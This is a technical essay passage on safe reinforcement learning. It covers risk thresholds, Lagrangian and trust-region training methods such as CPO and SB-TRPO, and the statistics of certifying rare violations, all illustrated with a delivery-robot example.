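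Designers face the same question when they choose a time step. A limit of 0.001 per tenth of a second allows roughly ten times as much risk over a short run as a limit of 0.001 per second. A designer who uses a per-step limit should therefore choose the step length for a reason related to the harm, not because it is convenient for simulation.

A limit on the *rate* of violations avoids Smith and Jackson's objection. If the average collision probability per delivery must be at most 0.001, any number of deliveries by the long route is acceptable, because combining acts that meet the limit cannot raise the average above it. But total harm grows with the number of deliveries. Lazar describes the moral version in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*. A person may drive to the shops despite a tiny chance of killing someone, but if enough people do so for long enough, somebody is sure to die for the sake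 of trivial benefits. Most societies evidently accept this for driving. An owner who does not accept it for a fleet of robots also needs a limit on total harm.

### Limits for each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend thresholds differently in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*. They argue that if the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to, the threshold should apply to the risk each individual bears. The two skiers are different people, and each faces a 4% risk of being wrongly killed, so shooting both is acceptable.

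Huemer replies with an example in which the threshold is 10% and a soldier can end a just war in three ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. He can bomb a building where there is a 10% chance that all 500 occupants are innocent. Or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. The rule forbids only the first option, because only that one puts anyone above the threshold. Yet the expected numbers of innocent deaths are 0.101, 50 and one million, respectively.

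This is a strong objection to using only a per-person limit, but a weaker one to using that limit alongside other constraints. A designer can give each person near the robot a separate limit and add a budget for the expected total harm. The budget rules out the bombed city, and the separate limits prevent the robot from concentrating all the risk on one street.

### Where a threshold could come from

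None of these replies explains why the threshold should be 5% or 0.001. Tarsney tries to justify a threshold using *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. In his example, somebody wants to go to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise counts as infinitely good and breaking one as infinitely bad. If there was no promise, painting is worth 5 and the game 20. Painting dominates the game exactly when the probability of a promise is at least 0.5.

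Tarsney concedes that 0.5 is far too lax for serious prohibitions, and that stricter rules would need another justification. Dominance justifies an even weaker rule for the robot. The figure of 0.5 depends on painting having a chance of being infinitely good. Standing still has no such chance because it keeps no promise, so it dominates the short route only if a collision is certain.

Huemer would replace the absolute prohibition with a large but finite weight $W$ on a violation, so that a probability $p$ of a violation counts as $pW$. This is the collision penalty from the first section. It treats each act independently and never forbids two acts together that it permits separately. It is also closely related to a chance constraint, because at any tolerance above zero, the robot's optimal policy under the constraint is also optimal for a penalty equal to the Lagrange multiplier. An owner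 who sets $\delta=0.01$ has in effect set the collision penalty at 211 units of reward, and one who sets $\delta=0.0001$ has set it at 6,000. It seems sensible to work out this penalty and ask whether it is acceptable, since every tolerance above zero implies one.

### What counts as a violation

The robot's behaviour at the strictest limits depends heavily on what counts as a violation. Suppose it carries medicine, and the patient comes to harm in 0.5% of runs without a delivery. The table compares three definitions of a violation. A run with more than one kind of harm counts once.

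| Violation | Stand still | Long route | Short route | Choice under strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 0 | 0.001 | 0.02 | Stand still |
| A collision with a cost above 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | Short route |
| Any collision, or harm to a patient without medicine | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.02 | Long route |

Every row has the same routes and rewards, but the robot chooses a different option under each definition. Under the second definition, it ignores gentle collisions and earns 10 at a tolerance of zero. Under the third, no policy can meet a tolerance below 0.001, and at exactly 0.001 the robot must deliver on every run.

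A narrow definition can therefore make a ban on all risk workable. Huemer discusses a moral version, the doctrine of double effect, which in its absolute form forbids harming innocent people intentionally but may allow harm as a side effect. People can perhaps be certain of their own intentions, and therefore certain that they are obeying. A designer could similarly forbid the robot to drive into a person it has detected, which a good controller might never do. Huemer points out that some uncertainty remains, because the agent may intend to harm a particular person without knowing whether that person is innocent. The robot's detector can also miss people, and collisions with them would still cause injuries without counting as violations.

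Counting harm from inaction has the opposite effect, because doing nothing is no longer an easy way to satisfy a strict limit. This is clearly right in the doctor's case, since a doctor following a rule that counted only deaths caused by the drugs would let the patient die.

But combining both kinds of harm into a single probability makes them interchangeable. On the long route, the robot accepts a 0.001 chance of hitting someone to avoid a 0.005 chance of harm to the patient. That reduces harm overall, but the pedestrian did not agree to the exchange, and many absolutists deny that preventing one harm justifies causing another. An owner who shares their view can set separate limits for collisions and for patients left without medicine, but the two limits may conflict. If the probability of a collision must stay below 0.0005, the robot can drive on fewer than half of its runs, and more than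 0.25% of runs will end in harm to a patient.

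## Training a policy to the constraint

When a problem is too large to solve exactly, or its model is unknown, the designer has to train a policy instead. A neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$ gives the probability of each action. Each update runs the current policy, uses the recorded runs to estimate how small changes to $\theta$ would alter the expected reward and the expected cost, and then changes $\theta$ slightly. These estimates are the *reward gradient* $\nabla J$ and the *cost gradient* $\nabla J_c$. Changes that raise the expected reward often raise the expected cost too, and training methods differ mainly in how they combine the two gradients.

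### Adjusting the price of cost

Lagrangian methods put a price $\lambda$ on cost, the Lagrange multiplier, and adjust it during training. Each round changes the policy and then the price:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\eta\,\big(\nabla J-\lambda_k\nabla J_c\big),$$
$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big\{0,\;\lambda_k+K\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d)\big\}.$$

Here $\eta$ and $K$ are step sizes. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

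Suppose the delivery robot has a cost budget of 0.015 and chooses the short route with probability $x$ and the long route otherwise. As before, the best policy has $x=0.5$ and the optimal Lagrange multiplier is 400. Training raises $x$ when the multiplier is below 400 and lowers it when the multiplier is above 400.

If the price starts at zero, the robot soon takes the short route every time. The price climbs, but $x$ does not begin to fall until the price passes 400. The price then keeps climbing until $x$ is back to 0.5, and by that time it is too high, so $x$ falls well below 0.5. The price therefore peaks as the cost crosses the budget, a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. If we treat $x$ as the parameter and take very small steps, then near the solution

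$$\ddot{x}=-10^{-4}\,\eta K\,(x-0.5).$$

This is the equation of a frictionless pendulum, so the swings never die out. The policy is over budget half the time, even though its average cost over a full cycle equals the budget. In many problems, the curvature of the reward and cost functions adds some damping.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw such oscillations, or a slow recovery from overshoot, in most of the simulated Safety Gym tasks they tried. They point out that the usual price is a running sum of past violations, which control engineers call *integral* control. Their remedy adds a term for the current violation and another for any recent increase in cost. With $e_k=J_c(\pi_k)-d$ and $I_k$ for the running sum of violations, which cannot go below zero, the price is

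$$\lambda_k=\max\big\{0,\;K_P\,e_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\big(J_c(\pi_k)-J_c(\pi_{k-1})\big)^+\big\}.$$

The proportional term, $K_P e_k$, adds the missing damping. In the robot example, it adds $-10^{-4}\eta K_P\,\dot{x}$ to the right-hand side of the pendulum equation, so the oscillations shrink. The derivative term raises the multiplier before the policy reaches its cost budget.

Increasing the integral gain $K_I$ alone can also stop the oscillations, but it lowers reward. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, Stooke and colleagues found that a large $K_I$ made the Lagrange multiplier jump between extremes, which left the agent few updates for learning the task. Adding a proportional term kept cost closer to the limit and reward high over a wide range of $K_I$.

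The right Lagrange multiplier depends on the scale of the reward, so step sizes that work at one scale can be too small at another. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. With this change, learning on a navigation task looked nearly the same when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

Two 2026 papers address the same problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* uses a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances, and includes the plain multiplier update and the version by Stooke and colleagues as special cases. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* reports that oscillation gets worse when a neural network sets a separate multiplier for every state. The network can spread a hazard's high multiplier to nearby safe states, or lose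 it as the policy changes and the agent visits other states.

### Why the price cannot fall at a zero limit

If costs are never negative and $d=0$, the policy can never be under budget. Each round adds $K J_c(\pi_k)$, which is zero or positive, to the multiplier. As Wagner and colleagues note, the multiplier can then never decrease, so the result depends heavily on its initial value. The proportional term can still fall as violations become smaller, but the running sum cannot.

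For the original delivery robot, this does not harm the final policy. The robot takes the short route until the multiplier reaches 400, takes the long route until it reaches 600, and then stands still, which is the correct policy when the limit is zero. But with $K=1$ and a policy that responds immediately, the robot takes about 40,000 updates to reach that policy and keeps colliding throughout.

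The harm comes when a safe and useful policy takes practice to learn. Suppose the fenced path, with its reward of 5.9, is free of risk only for a skilled driver, and the robot still drives it clumsily, at an expected cost of 0.001 per trip. If earlier accidents have pushed the Lagrange multiplier to 10,000, each trip incurs a penalty of 10, more than the reward. The robot stops using the path before it has learned to drive it safely, and the multiplier never falls enough for it to try again.

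If the multiplier $\lambda$ starts low, the policy can remain unsafe for a long time. For the robot with the speed control, the multiplier never stops rising. When $\lambda$ is above 250, the robot's best speed is $250/\lambda$ and its expected cost is $1250/\lambda^2$, where each collision has a cost of 1. The multiplier therefore grows roughly as the cube root of the number of updates, so a thousand times as many updates raise it tenfold and reduce the expected cost by a factor of 100.

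The range of penalties that work can be narrow. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with fixed penalties. A penalty of 1 produced policies with very high costs, and a penalty of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward. In two simpler tasks, starting an adjustable penalty at 1,000 kept the policy within its cost limit but could substantially reduce its reward, even though the limit was positive and the penalty could decrease during training.

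### Looking for a safe update nearby

Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, the method that Achiam and colleagues introduced, does not carry a price over from one round to the next. It looks for the best policy close to the current one that meets the limit:

$$\max_\pi\;\hat{J}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\hat{J}_c(\pi)\le d,\quad D(\pi,\pi_k)\le\kappa.$$

Here $\hat{J}$ and $\hat{J}_c$ are estimates from runs of the current policy, and $D$ measures how much the action probabilities change, averaged over the states the current policy visits. The policies with $D\le\kappa$ form the *trust region*. The estimates rely on the new policy visiting each state about as often as the current one does, which is reasonable to assume only if the two policies are close.

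An update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its cost and both gradients.
2. Approximate reward and cost by straight-line functions of $\theta$, and $D$ by a quadratic one.
3. If some point in the trust region meets the cost limit, choose the one with the highest estimated reward. If none does, take a *recovery step*, which reduces cost as much as possible and ignores reward.
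4. Shorten the step if the recorded data show that it breaks the conditions.

CPO computes a new multiplier at every update instead of building one up gradually. Achiam and colleagues found that it kept cost near the limit through most of training. The Lagrangian method they compared it with usually reached the limit in the end, but overshot on the way. In one task, the Lagrangian method's cost rose sharply around update 350, when a four-legged robot learned to run. In a later Safety Gym comparison by Ray and colleagues, however, simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better, according to Stooke and colleagues.

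CPO's formal guarantee is also loose. If the estimates are exact, an update that satisfies the conditions above has a true cost of at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost under the old policy. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\kappa=0.01$, the values that Wagner and colleagues used, the second term is about $1400\,\varepsilon$. A bound that wide says little about a limit near zero.

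### A safe policy that CPO never learns

Wagner and colleagues describe a small deterministic MDP in which recovery steps lead CPO away from the best policy. If the agent is a delivery robot, it first chooses between entering a building, which earns a reward of 1, and staying outside. If it enters, it then chooses between driving carefully, which is safe, and driving recklessly, which causes a collision. The best policy is to enter and drive carefully, which earns the full reward at no cost.

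Let $p$ be the probability of entering and $q$ the probability of reckless driving after entering. Ignoring discounting, the reward is $p$ and the expected cost is $pq$. Suppose the limit is zero and both probabilities start strictly between 0 and 1. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Wagner and colleagues measure $D$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current policy to the new one, $\sum_a\pi_k(a|s)\log\frac{\pi_k(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}$. This is infinite if the new policy never takes an action that the current one sometimes takes.
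2. The trust region therefore contains no policy with $p=0$ or $q=0$, so every policy in it has a positive cost.
3. CPO must take a recovery step at every update, which means making $pq$ as small as it can.
4. Raising $p$ would increase the cost and use up part of the permitted change, so no recovery step ever does it.

The robot learns to drive carefully, but it also learns to stay outside. Let $p$ be the probability that it enters and $q$ the probability that it drives recklessly once inside. With very small steps, $(1-q)\,p/(1-p)$ stays constant. If both probabilities start at 0.5, the robot ends up entering only a third of the time. If $p$ starts at 0.5 but $q$ starts at 0.9, it ends up entering about 9% of the time. This is overly conservative, since always entering and driving carefully would earn the full reward at zero cost.

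The proof depends on the direction of the divergence. Achiam and colleagues measure it from the new policy to the current one, and this divergence stays finite when the new policy drops an action. An exact version of their update could therefore eliminate reckless driving and then raise $p$. Neural networks usually give every action a nonzero probability, so the true cost never reaches zero. But a batch of runs without a collision has an estimated cost of zero, and CPO may then return to optimizing reward. The example shows why recovery steps can make a policy timid, but it does not prove that every implementation of CPO gets stuck.

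Like CPO, the method of Mestres and colleagues includes recovery steps. It normally follows the reward gradient as closely as its safety condition allows, but when no update meets that condition, it switches to reducing cost alone.

### Asking for only part of the available reduction

The alternative that Wagner and colleagues propose, SB-TRPO, has no recovery step. Let $c_k^*$ be the lowest cost of any policy in the trust region. Each update solves

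$$\max_\pi\;J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le J_c(\pi_k)-\beta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k)-c_k^*\big),\quad D(\pi_k,\pi)\le\kappa.$$

The designer chooses $\beta$, the fraction of the available cost reduction that each update must achieve. If the current cost is 0.25 and the lowest cost within the trust region is 0.21, then $\beta=0.75$ requires a cost of at most 0.22. The update can increase reward within that bound. Setting $\beta=1$ reproduces CPO with a cost limit of zero, except that when several recovery steps have equally low cost, it chooses the one with the highest reward.

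In the building example with both probabilities at 0.5 and a small trust region, $\beta=0.75$ lets the robot enter more often from the first update, because a larger cut in reckless driving offsets the extra entries.

By the convergence theorem from the previous section, this idealised update converges to the lowest cost and, among policies with that cost, to the highest reward. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, exact values for reward and cost, and an exact solution to every update. The cost result holds for $0<\beta\le 1$, but the reward result needs $\beta<1$.

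The proof assumes that a better zero-cost policy exists near the current one. It mixes the two by weighting their occupancy measures, with a share $\beta$ for the zero-cost policy. The mixture's cost is $(1-\beta)J_c(\pi_k)$, which always meets the requirement because $c_k^*$ cannot be negative. If $\beta<1$, the mixture still sometimes takes every action that the current policy takes, so its divergence is finite and it can fit inside the trust region. If $\beta=1$, the mixture is the zero-cost policy itself, whose divergence may be infinite. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

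For neural networks, the method uses an approximation. It computes the step $\Delta_r$ that would raise reward most within the trust region and the step $\Delta_c$ that would reduce cost most, then takes

$$\Delta=(1-\mu)\,\Delta_r+\mu\,\Delta_c,$$

with the smallest $\mu$ that delivers the required share of the cost reduction. If the gradients are exact and the step is small enough, cost falls whenever its gradient is not zero. With $\beta<1$, reward does not fall as long as $\Delta_c$ does not itself reduce reward, meaning that it is at most 90° from the reward gradient.

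The building example does not meet that last condition. With $\beta=0.75$, the blend raises reward only when the angle between the steps $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_c$, measured in the geometry of the trust region, is below about 104°. When both probabilities are 0.5, the angle is about 125°. If the updates are small, the robot therefore enters less often at first, with $p$ falling to about 0.43, and enters more often only after it has mostly learned to drive carefully. The practical method still avoids the trap, but less directly than the idealised one.

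Wagner and colleagues also measured the angle between each update and the reward gradient in a task where a simulated car must circle inside a boundary. An angle below 90° means a small enough step in that direction raises reward. For SB-TRPO the angles were mostly between 60° and 70°. For CPO and a related method, C-TRPO, they were mostly around or above 90°, and the trained cars moved back and forth near the centre instead of circling. SB-TRPO's updates were less closely aligned with the direction that reduces cost than those of the other two methods, but they stayed well within 75° of it.

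This fits the explanation that many of CPO's updates are recovery steps, but the evidence is indirect, because an ordinary CPO update can also be nearly perpendicular to the reward gradient when the cost limit tightly restricts it. Counting the recovery steps would show whether the explanation is correct.

### Putting the remaining budget in the state

*Saute RL* (2022) instead adds the remaining budget to the state the agent observes, as with chance constraints on total cost, and penalizes the agent heavily once the budget is below zero. The aim is to keep every run within budget with probability 1.

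In the earlier example of two trips with a total budget of 1, this requirement rules out the long route. If the robot cannot see its remaining budget, it can take the short route on only one trip, for a reward of 10. If it can see the budget, it takes the short route on the first trip and again on the second unless it has collided, earning 19.8 on average.

Training can also start each run with a randomly chosen budget, so that one network learns how to act under all of them. The owner can then set the budget when the robot goes into use. *Saute RL* acknowledges that a guarantee with probability 1 can be too restrictive and that the method does not prevent violations during training. A follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), tries to reduce those violations by using either a controller or a separate learning algorithm to change the starting budget during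 training.

Knowing the remaining budget helps the agent little when the budget starts at zero. The remaining budget stays at zero until the first violation, so the agent learns only whether it has already failed. The penalty also has to be large enough to discourage small risks, so the problem of choosing its size returns.

### Correcting a violation according to its distance

Belouadah and colleagues keep the Lagrange multiplier but add an immediate correction when the policy exceeds its cost limit. Let $g=J_c(\pi)-d$ be the size of the violation. The more steeply cost changes with the policy parameters $\theta$, the smaller the change in $\theta$ needed to remove the violation. To a first approximation, the shortest such change has length $g/\lVert\nabla g\rVert$. For a violation of 0.1, that is 0.05 if the gradient has length 2 and 0.5 if it has length 0.2.

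Their method, CSPO, therefore uses the effective price

$$\lambda+f\,\frac{\max(g,0)}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2+\epsilon},$$

where $f$ is the fraction of the violation to remove and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The extra term acts much like the proportional term of Stooke and colleagues, with a strength that adapts to the gradient. It vanishes when the policy is within its limit, so it does not change the solutions of the original problem. Gradient estimates can be unreliable where cost is nearly flat, and the practical version accordingly smooths and limits the correction.

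With a limit of zero, CSPO's accumulated Lagrange multiplier still cannot fall, although the correction shrinks as the violation does. Its analysis also relies on Slater's condition, which never holds when costs are non-negative and the limit is zero.

### Diagnosing a failed training run

If a robot stands still at the end of training, training may have got stuck, the Lagrange multiplier may be too high, or standing still may be the best policy that the constraint allows. The final reward and cost can be the same in all three cases, so the designer also has to record the multiplier, the number of recovery steps and the angle between updates and the reward gradient.

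| What training shows | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Cost levels off above the limit even when training ignores reward, from several starting policies. With reward restored, the multiplier keeps rising but cost does not fall. | The constraint may be infeasible. | Look for a lower bound on the risk of every policy. If it exceeds the limit, add a safer option or reconsider the tolerance. |
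| Cost swings above and below the limit, and the multiplier peaks as cost crosses it. | The multiplier reacts too late. | Add a proportional term or a correction like CSPO's. |
| Reward stays flat, most updates are recovery steps or lie at 90° or more to the reward gradient, and different starting policies end with very different rewards. | The optimiser is stuck. | Start from a policy known to be safe and useful, or require only part of the available cost reduction at each update. |
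| Cost is far below a positive limit, or zero at a zero limit, while reward is poor and the multiplier is high. | The multiplier may be too large. | Continue from the same policy with a lower multiplier. At a positive limit, also let it fall faster. Check the relative scale of reward and cost. |
| Reward is poor, but neither a lower multiplier nor a new starting policy leads to a better policy within the limit. | The limit itself may leave little reward. | Compare the result with the best reward attainable under the limit, if a simplified model can provide it. Then add a safer option or reconsider the limit. |

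The delivery robot example shows how to tell the last two rows apart. Suppose the robot stands still under a limit of zero with a multiplier of 10,000, and the designer lowers the multiplier to 500. If the robot has only its original options, it switches to the long route and breaks the limit, so the high multiplier was not the reason for its low reward. If the fenced path is available, the robot can practise on it again, because clumsy driving there now incurs a penalty of only 0.5. The long route is worth only 1 at this multiplier, so the path is the better choice. Once the robot can drive the path without collisions, it earns 5.9 within the limit.

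## Estimating and certifying rare violations

So far, the designer has known the delivery robot's collision probabilities. With a newly trained policy, the designer usually has only a count of the test runs that ended in a violation, and must use that count to judge whether the policy meets the tolerance $\delta$.

### How many clean runs a tolerance needs

Suppose each run ends in a violation with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $N$ runs are all clean is then $(1-p)^N$. A large $p$ makes a clean record unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against large values of $p$. The 95% upper bound is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

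$$(1-p)^N=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

Certifying a tolerance of 0.001 therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a violation, and certifying 0.000001 takes about 3 million. At one minute per run, the first test lasts about two days and the second nearly six years.

Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and warns that a drug may still cause a reaction that no trial participant had. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that allows other confidence levels. The 3 becomes 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%.

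The upper bound never reaches zero, so no number of clean runs can certify a tolerance of zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a corresponding limit for the lower bound on the probability of harm, which is zero whenever no sampled response is harmful, however often harm really occurs. A clean sample therefore cannot distinguish a model that never produces harmful text from one that rarely does.

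Passing the test is also hard for a policy that only just meets its tolerance. The long route's collision probability is exactly 0.001, so it has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a collision. To have a 90% chance of passing, a policy needs a violation probability of about 0.000035, roughly 1/28 of the tolerance. A designer who can run only the shortest test therefore has a reason to train an overly conservative policy. A longer test that allows some violations is less strict on policies below the tolerance. With about 25,500 runs and up to 17 violations allowed, a policy with a violation probability of 0.0005 has a 90% chance of passing, while one at 0.001 still has only a 5% chance.

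### After a failure

With $k$ failures, the upper bound is the largest probability $q$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would still have a 5% chance. This is the one-sided *Clopper–Pearson* bound. For one failure and a small $q$, writing $x=qN$ gives

$$e^{-x}(1+x)=0.05,\qquad x\approx4.74,$$

so the bound rises from about $3/N$ to $4.74/N$.

| Failures | 95% upper bound | Runs needed to certify 0.001 |
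|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.00/N$ | 3,000 |
| 1 | $4.74/N$ | 4,740 |
| 2 | $6.30/N$ | 6,300 |
| 5 | $10.51/N$ | 10,510 |
| 10 | $16.96/N$ | 16,960 |

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends Clopper–Pearson as a safe default for yes-or-no outcomes, because its coverage holds at every sample size. Intervals based on the normal distribution can be too narrow. After one failure in 3,000 runs, the normal approximation gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.0009, which is below the tolerance of 0.001, so the policy would pass. The Clopper–Pearson bound is about 0.0016, which is above the tolerance. With no failures, the normal approximation gives an upper bound of zero.

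The designer has to fix the length of the test in advance. Suppose the plan is 3,000 runs, and after one failure the designer adds 1,740 more to try to meet the requirement in the second row of the table. A policy exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. If the designer instead repairs the policy after the failure, the result is a new policy, and its count of clean runs starts from zero.

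The runs must also be independent and resemble the conditions of use. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying trained policies in simulation, resets the simulator to a new random state before every episode for this reason. Independence is harder to achieve outdoors. Suppose the robot collides only on icy days, which make up one day in a hundred. A test of 100 trips a day for 30 days has a 74% chance of including no icy days. If it includes none, its 3,000 collision-free trips are closer to 30 independent observations, for which the upper bound is about 10%.

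### Why the test needs fresh runs

The theorem in *Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries* (2026), which uses the same bound to certify motion plans, applies to one fixed policy, not to a policy that the designer picked because its test results looked good.

Suppose a designer trains 100 policies, each with a true violation probability of 0.001, and tests each on 3,000 runs. On average, about five will show no violations by luck, and the chance that at least one does is 99.4%. If the designer picks one of these policies and reports an upper bound of 0.001 from the same runs, the bound is almost meaningless, because this procedure would nearly always produce a policy with no observed violations.

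The simplest remedy is to test the chosen policy on 3,000 new runs. The designer could instead make each original test strict enough to keep the chance of any false certificate below 5%. With 100 candidates, each test needs a 0.05% error rate, which takes about 7,600 clean runs per policy, or 760,000 in all.

Training runs are no better as evidence, because they come from many successive policies and the algorithm used their outcomes to change the policy. Both HC-RLHF and the algorithm of Thomas and colleagues therefore reserve data for the final test. But if the designer retrains and retests after each failure, every attempt is another chance to pass by luck, even with new data each time.

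### Why rare violations are hard to learn from

A training algorithm must estimate the violation probability and its gradient at every update, usually from far fewer runs than a certification test uses. Tangri and Calliess compare three kinds of constraint by the *relative variance* of their estimates, which is the variance divided by the square of the true value.

The most direct method records 1 for a run with a violation and 0 for any other run. This indicator has variance $p(1-p)$, so the average over $N$ runs has relative variance

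$$\frac{p(1-p)/N}{p^2}=\frac{1-p}{pN}\approx\frac{1}{pN}.$$

When the violation probability $p$ is estimated as the fraction of runs with a violation, the squared relative standard error is about one divided by the expected number of violations in the batch. With $p=0.001$ and 1,000 runs, the standard error is about as large as $p$ itself. Reducing it to 10% of $p$ takes about 100,000 runs. The gradient estimate is just as noisy, because only runs with a violation contribute to it. About 37% of batches of 1,000 runs contain no violation and give an estimated cost gradient of zero.

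CVaR has a similar problem, even though it measures severity. Let $\nu$ be the VaR, and suppose costs vary continuously, so that the excess $Y=(Z-\nu)^+$ is positive on exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of runs. On those runs, let $Y$ have mean $m$ and mean square $S$. The quantity that the algorithm averages is $Y/\alpha$, which has mean $m$ and mean square $S/\alpha$ over all runs. Its average over a batch therefore has relative variance

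$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{S}{\alpha m^2}-1\right)\approx\frac{S/m^2}{\alpha N}.$$

The ratio $S/m^2$ depends on the shape of the tail and is 2 if the excess follows an exponential distribution. If the shape stays about the same as $\alpha$ shrinks, the noise grows as $1/(\alpha N)$. Tangri and Calliess add that when costs have a maximum, the excess over the VaR can shrink along with $\alpha$, so the estimate of CVaR may remain accurate. This exception does not apply to the gradient.

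Mead and colleagues point out that the CVaR gradient can vanish when all the runs in the worst fraction have equally bad returns, because those returns don't indicate which actions are better. This is most likely early in training, when most runs go badly. To prevent it, they keep the cap on returns slightly above the score of a policy that does nothing, so that runs that achieve something still count for more. This assumes that the best risk-averse policy does better than doing nothing.

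The Cantelli constraint depends on the mean and variance of the cost, so every run with a positive cost contributes to the estimate. If a fraction $f$ of runs have a positive cost, the same calculation gives noise of order $1/(fN)$, which does not grow as the tolerance falls. When the cost is energy use, every run has a positive cost, so $f=1$. In a test on a small grid world with 30 random seeds, the relative variance rose as the tolerance fell for the indicator and CVaR constraints but stayed flat for the Cantelli constraint.

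The Cantelli constraint has no such benefit for the delivery robot. The robot incurs a cost only when it collides, so $f=p=0.001$ on the long route, and a batch without a collision gives no information about the mean or the variance.

The result also assumes that a few extreme runs do not dominate the averages, which can fail even when costs are frequent. Suppose every ordinary run costs 1, but one run in 10,000 costs 10,000. Here $f=1$, yet nearly all of the variance comes from the rare runs, and the relative variance of the estimated mean square is about $10{,}000/N$, as high as for an indicator with $p=0.0001$. About nine in ten batches of 1,000 runs contain no extreme run, and from each of those the algorithm would estimate a variance of zero and treat the policy as safe. The Cantelli constraint is therefore a good choice when harm builds up from frequent small costs, but a poor one for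 rare catastrophes.

### Canary at a 2% tolerance

Tangri and Calliess built the Cantelli constraint into a training method called Canary, which extends CPO. They tested it on three simulated tasks, each with a limit on the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a set level:

- In *EcoAnt*, a four-legged robot moves forward as fast as it can on a limited battery. The cost is the energy it uses, and the limit is 150.
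- In *PointGoal*, a robot heads for a randomly placed target and incurs costs in hazardous areas. The limit is 100.
- In *IcyLake*, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid and pays 1 for each visit to an icy tile. The limit is 5.5.

The tolerance was $\delta=0.02$ throughout. The comparison included PPO, a standard algorithm with no safety constraint; CPO, with the violation indicator as its cost; CPPO, which adds an adjustable CVaR penalty to PPO; and CVaR-CPO, which adds a CVaR limit to CPO. Tangri and Calliess trained each method with 30 random seeds and counted a seed as safe if its average violation rate over the second half of training was at most 0.02. Each cell below gives the average violation rate, the share of safe seeds and the average reward.

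| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.002 / 100% / 81 | 0.011 / 87% / 4.0 | 0.016 / 87% / 0.67 |
| CVaR-CPO | 0.038 / 0% / 123 | 0.015 / 87% / 6.4 | 0.020 / 53% / 0.93 |
| CPO | 0.030 / 0% / 203 | 0.060 / 0% / 12.1 | 0.041 / 7% / 0.96 |
| CPPO | 0.048 / 3% / 48 | 0.045 / 47% / 7.3 | 0.354 / 0% / 1.0 |
| PPO | 0.694 / 0% / 1321 | 0.512 / 0% / 69.0 | 0.308 / 0% / 1.0 |

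Canary had the lowest violation rate on every task, and its rate varied least during the second half of training. Poor tuning does not seem to explain the other methods' results. The researchers tuned only CPPO, and all 12 combinations of settings they tried had violation rates between 0.32 and 0.37 on IcyLake.

Canary's safety came with lower reward. On EcoAnt, its reward was 81 and CPO's was 203, though CPO violated the limit on every seed. The reward lost to excess caution is the gap between 81 and the best reward achievable at a violation rate of 0.02, which nobody has measured. Some of that gap is probably avoidable, because Canary's violation rate was a tenth of what the constraint allowed. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO was safe on as many seeds as Canary and had a reward of 6.4 against Canary's 4.0, but the standard errors (2.0 and 0.6) are too large to show a real difference.

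Tangri and Calliess also examined whether the caution came from the Cantelli inequality or from training. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every seed ended slightly outside the Cantelli constraint, so the low violation rates reflect the strictness of the inequality and not extra caution from training. The Cantelli guarantee therefore did not cover those policies, though they mostly met the tolerance. On IcyLake, 22 of the 30 seeds ended inside the constraint, so training gave up some reward that even the Cantelli constraint would have permitted.

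EcoAnt and PointGoal are also the two tasks on which a Gaussian model would have understated the violation rate so badly. The median policy's average cost was 6.1 standard deviations below the limit on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. At those margins, a Gaussian distribution predicts a violation rate of around $10^{-9}$ on EcoAnt, about 2 million times lower than the observed rate, and around $10^{-7}$ on PointGoal, about 30,000 times lower.

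These figures don't certify any particular policy, because the researchers measured violation rates while the policies were still changing, and the averages hide differences between seeds. On IcyLake, Canary's violation rate has a standard error of 0.007 over 30 seeds, which implies that at least one seed had a rate of about 5% or more, even though the average was within the limit. To certify a tolerance of 0.02, the designer would have to freeze one policy and observe no violations in 149 runs. A policy with Canary's average rate on EcoAnt would pass this test about 74% of the time, and one with CPO's rate would pass about 1% of the time.

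### Certifying the training data, or refusing to

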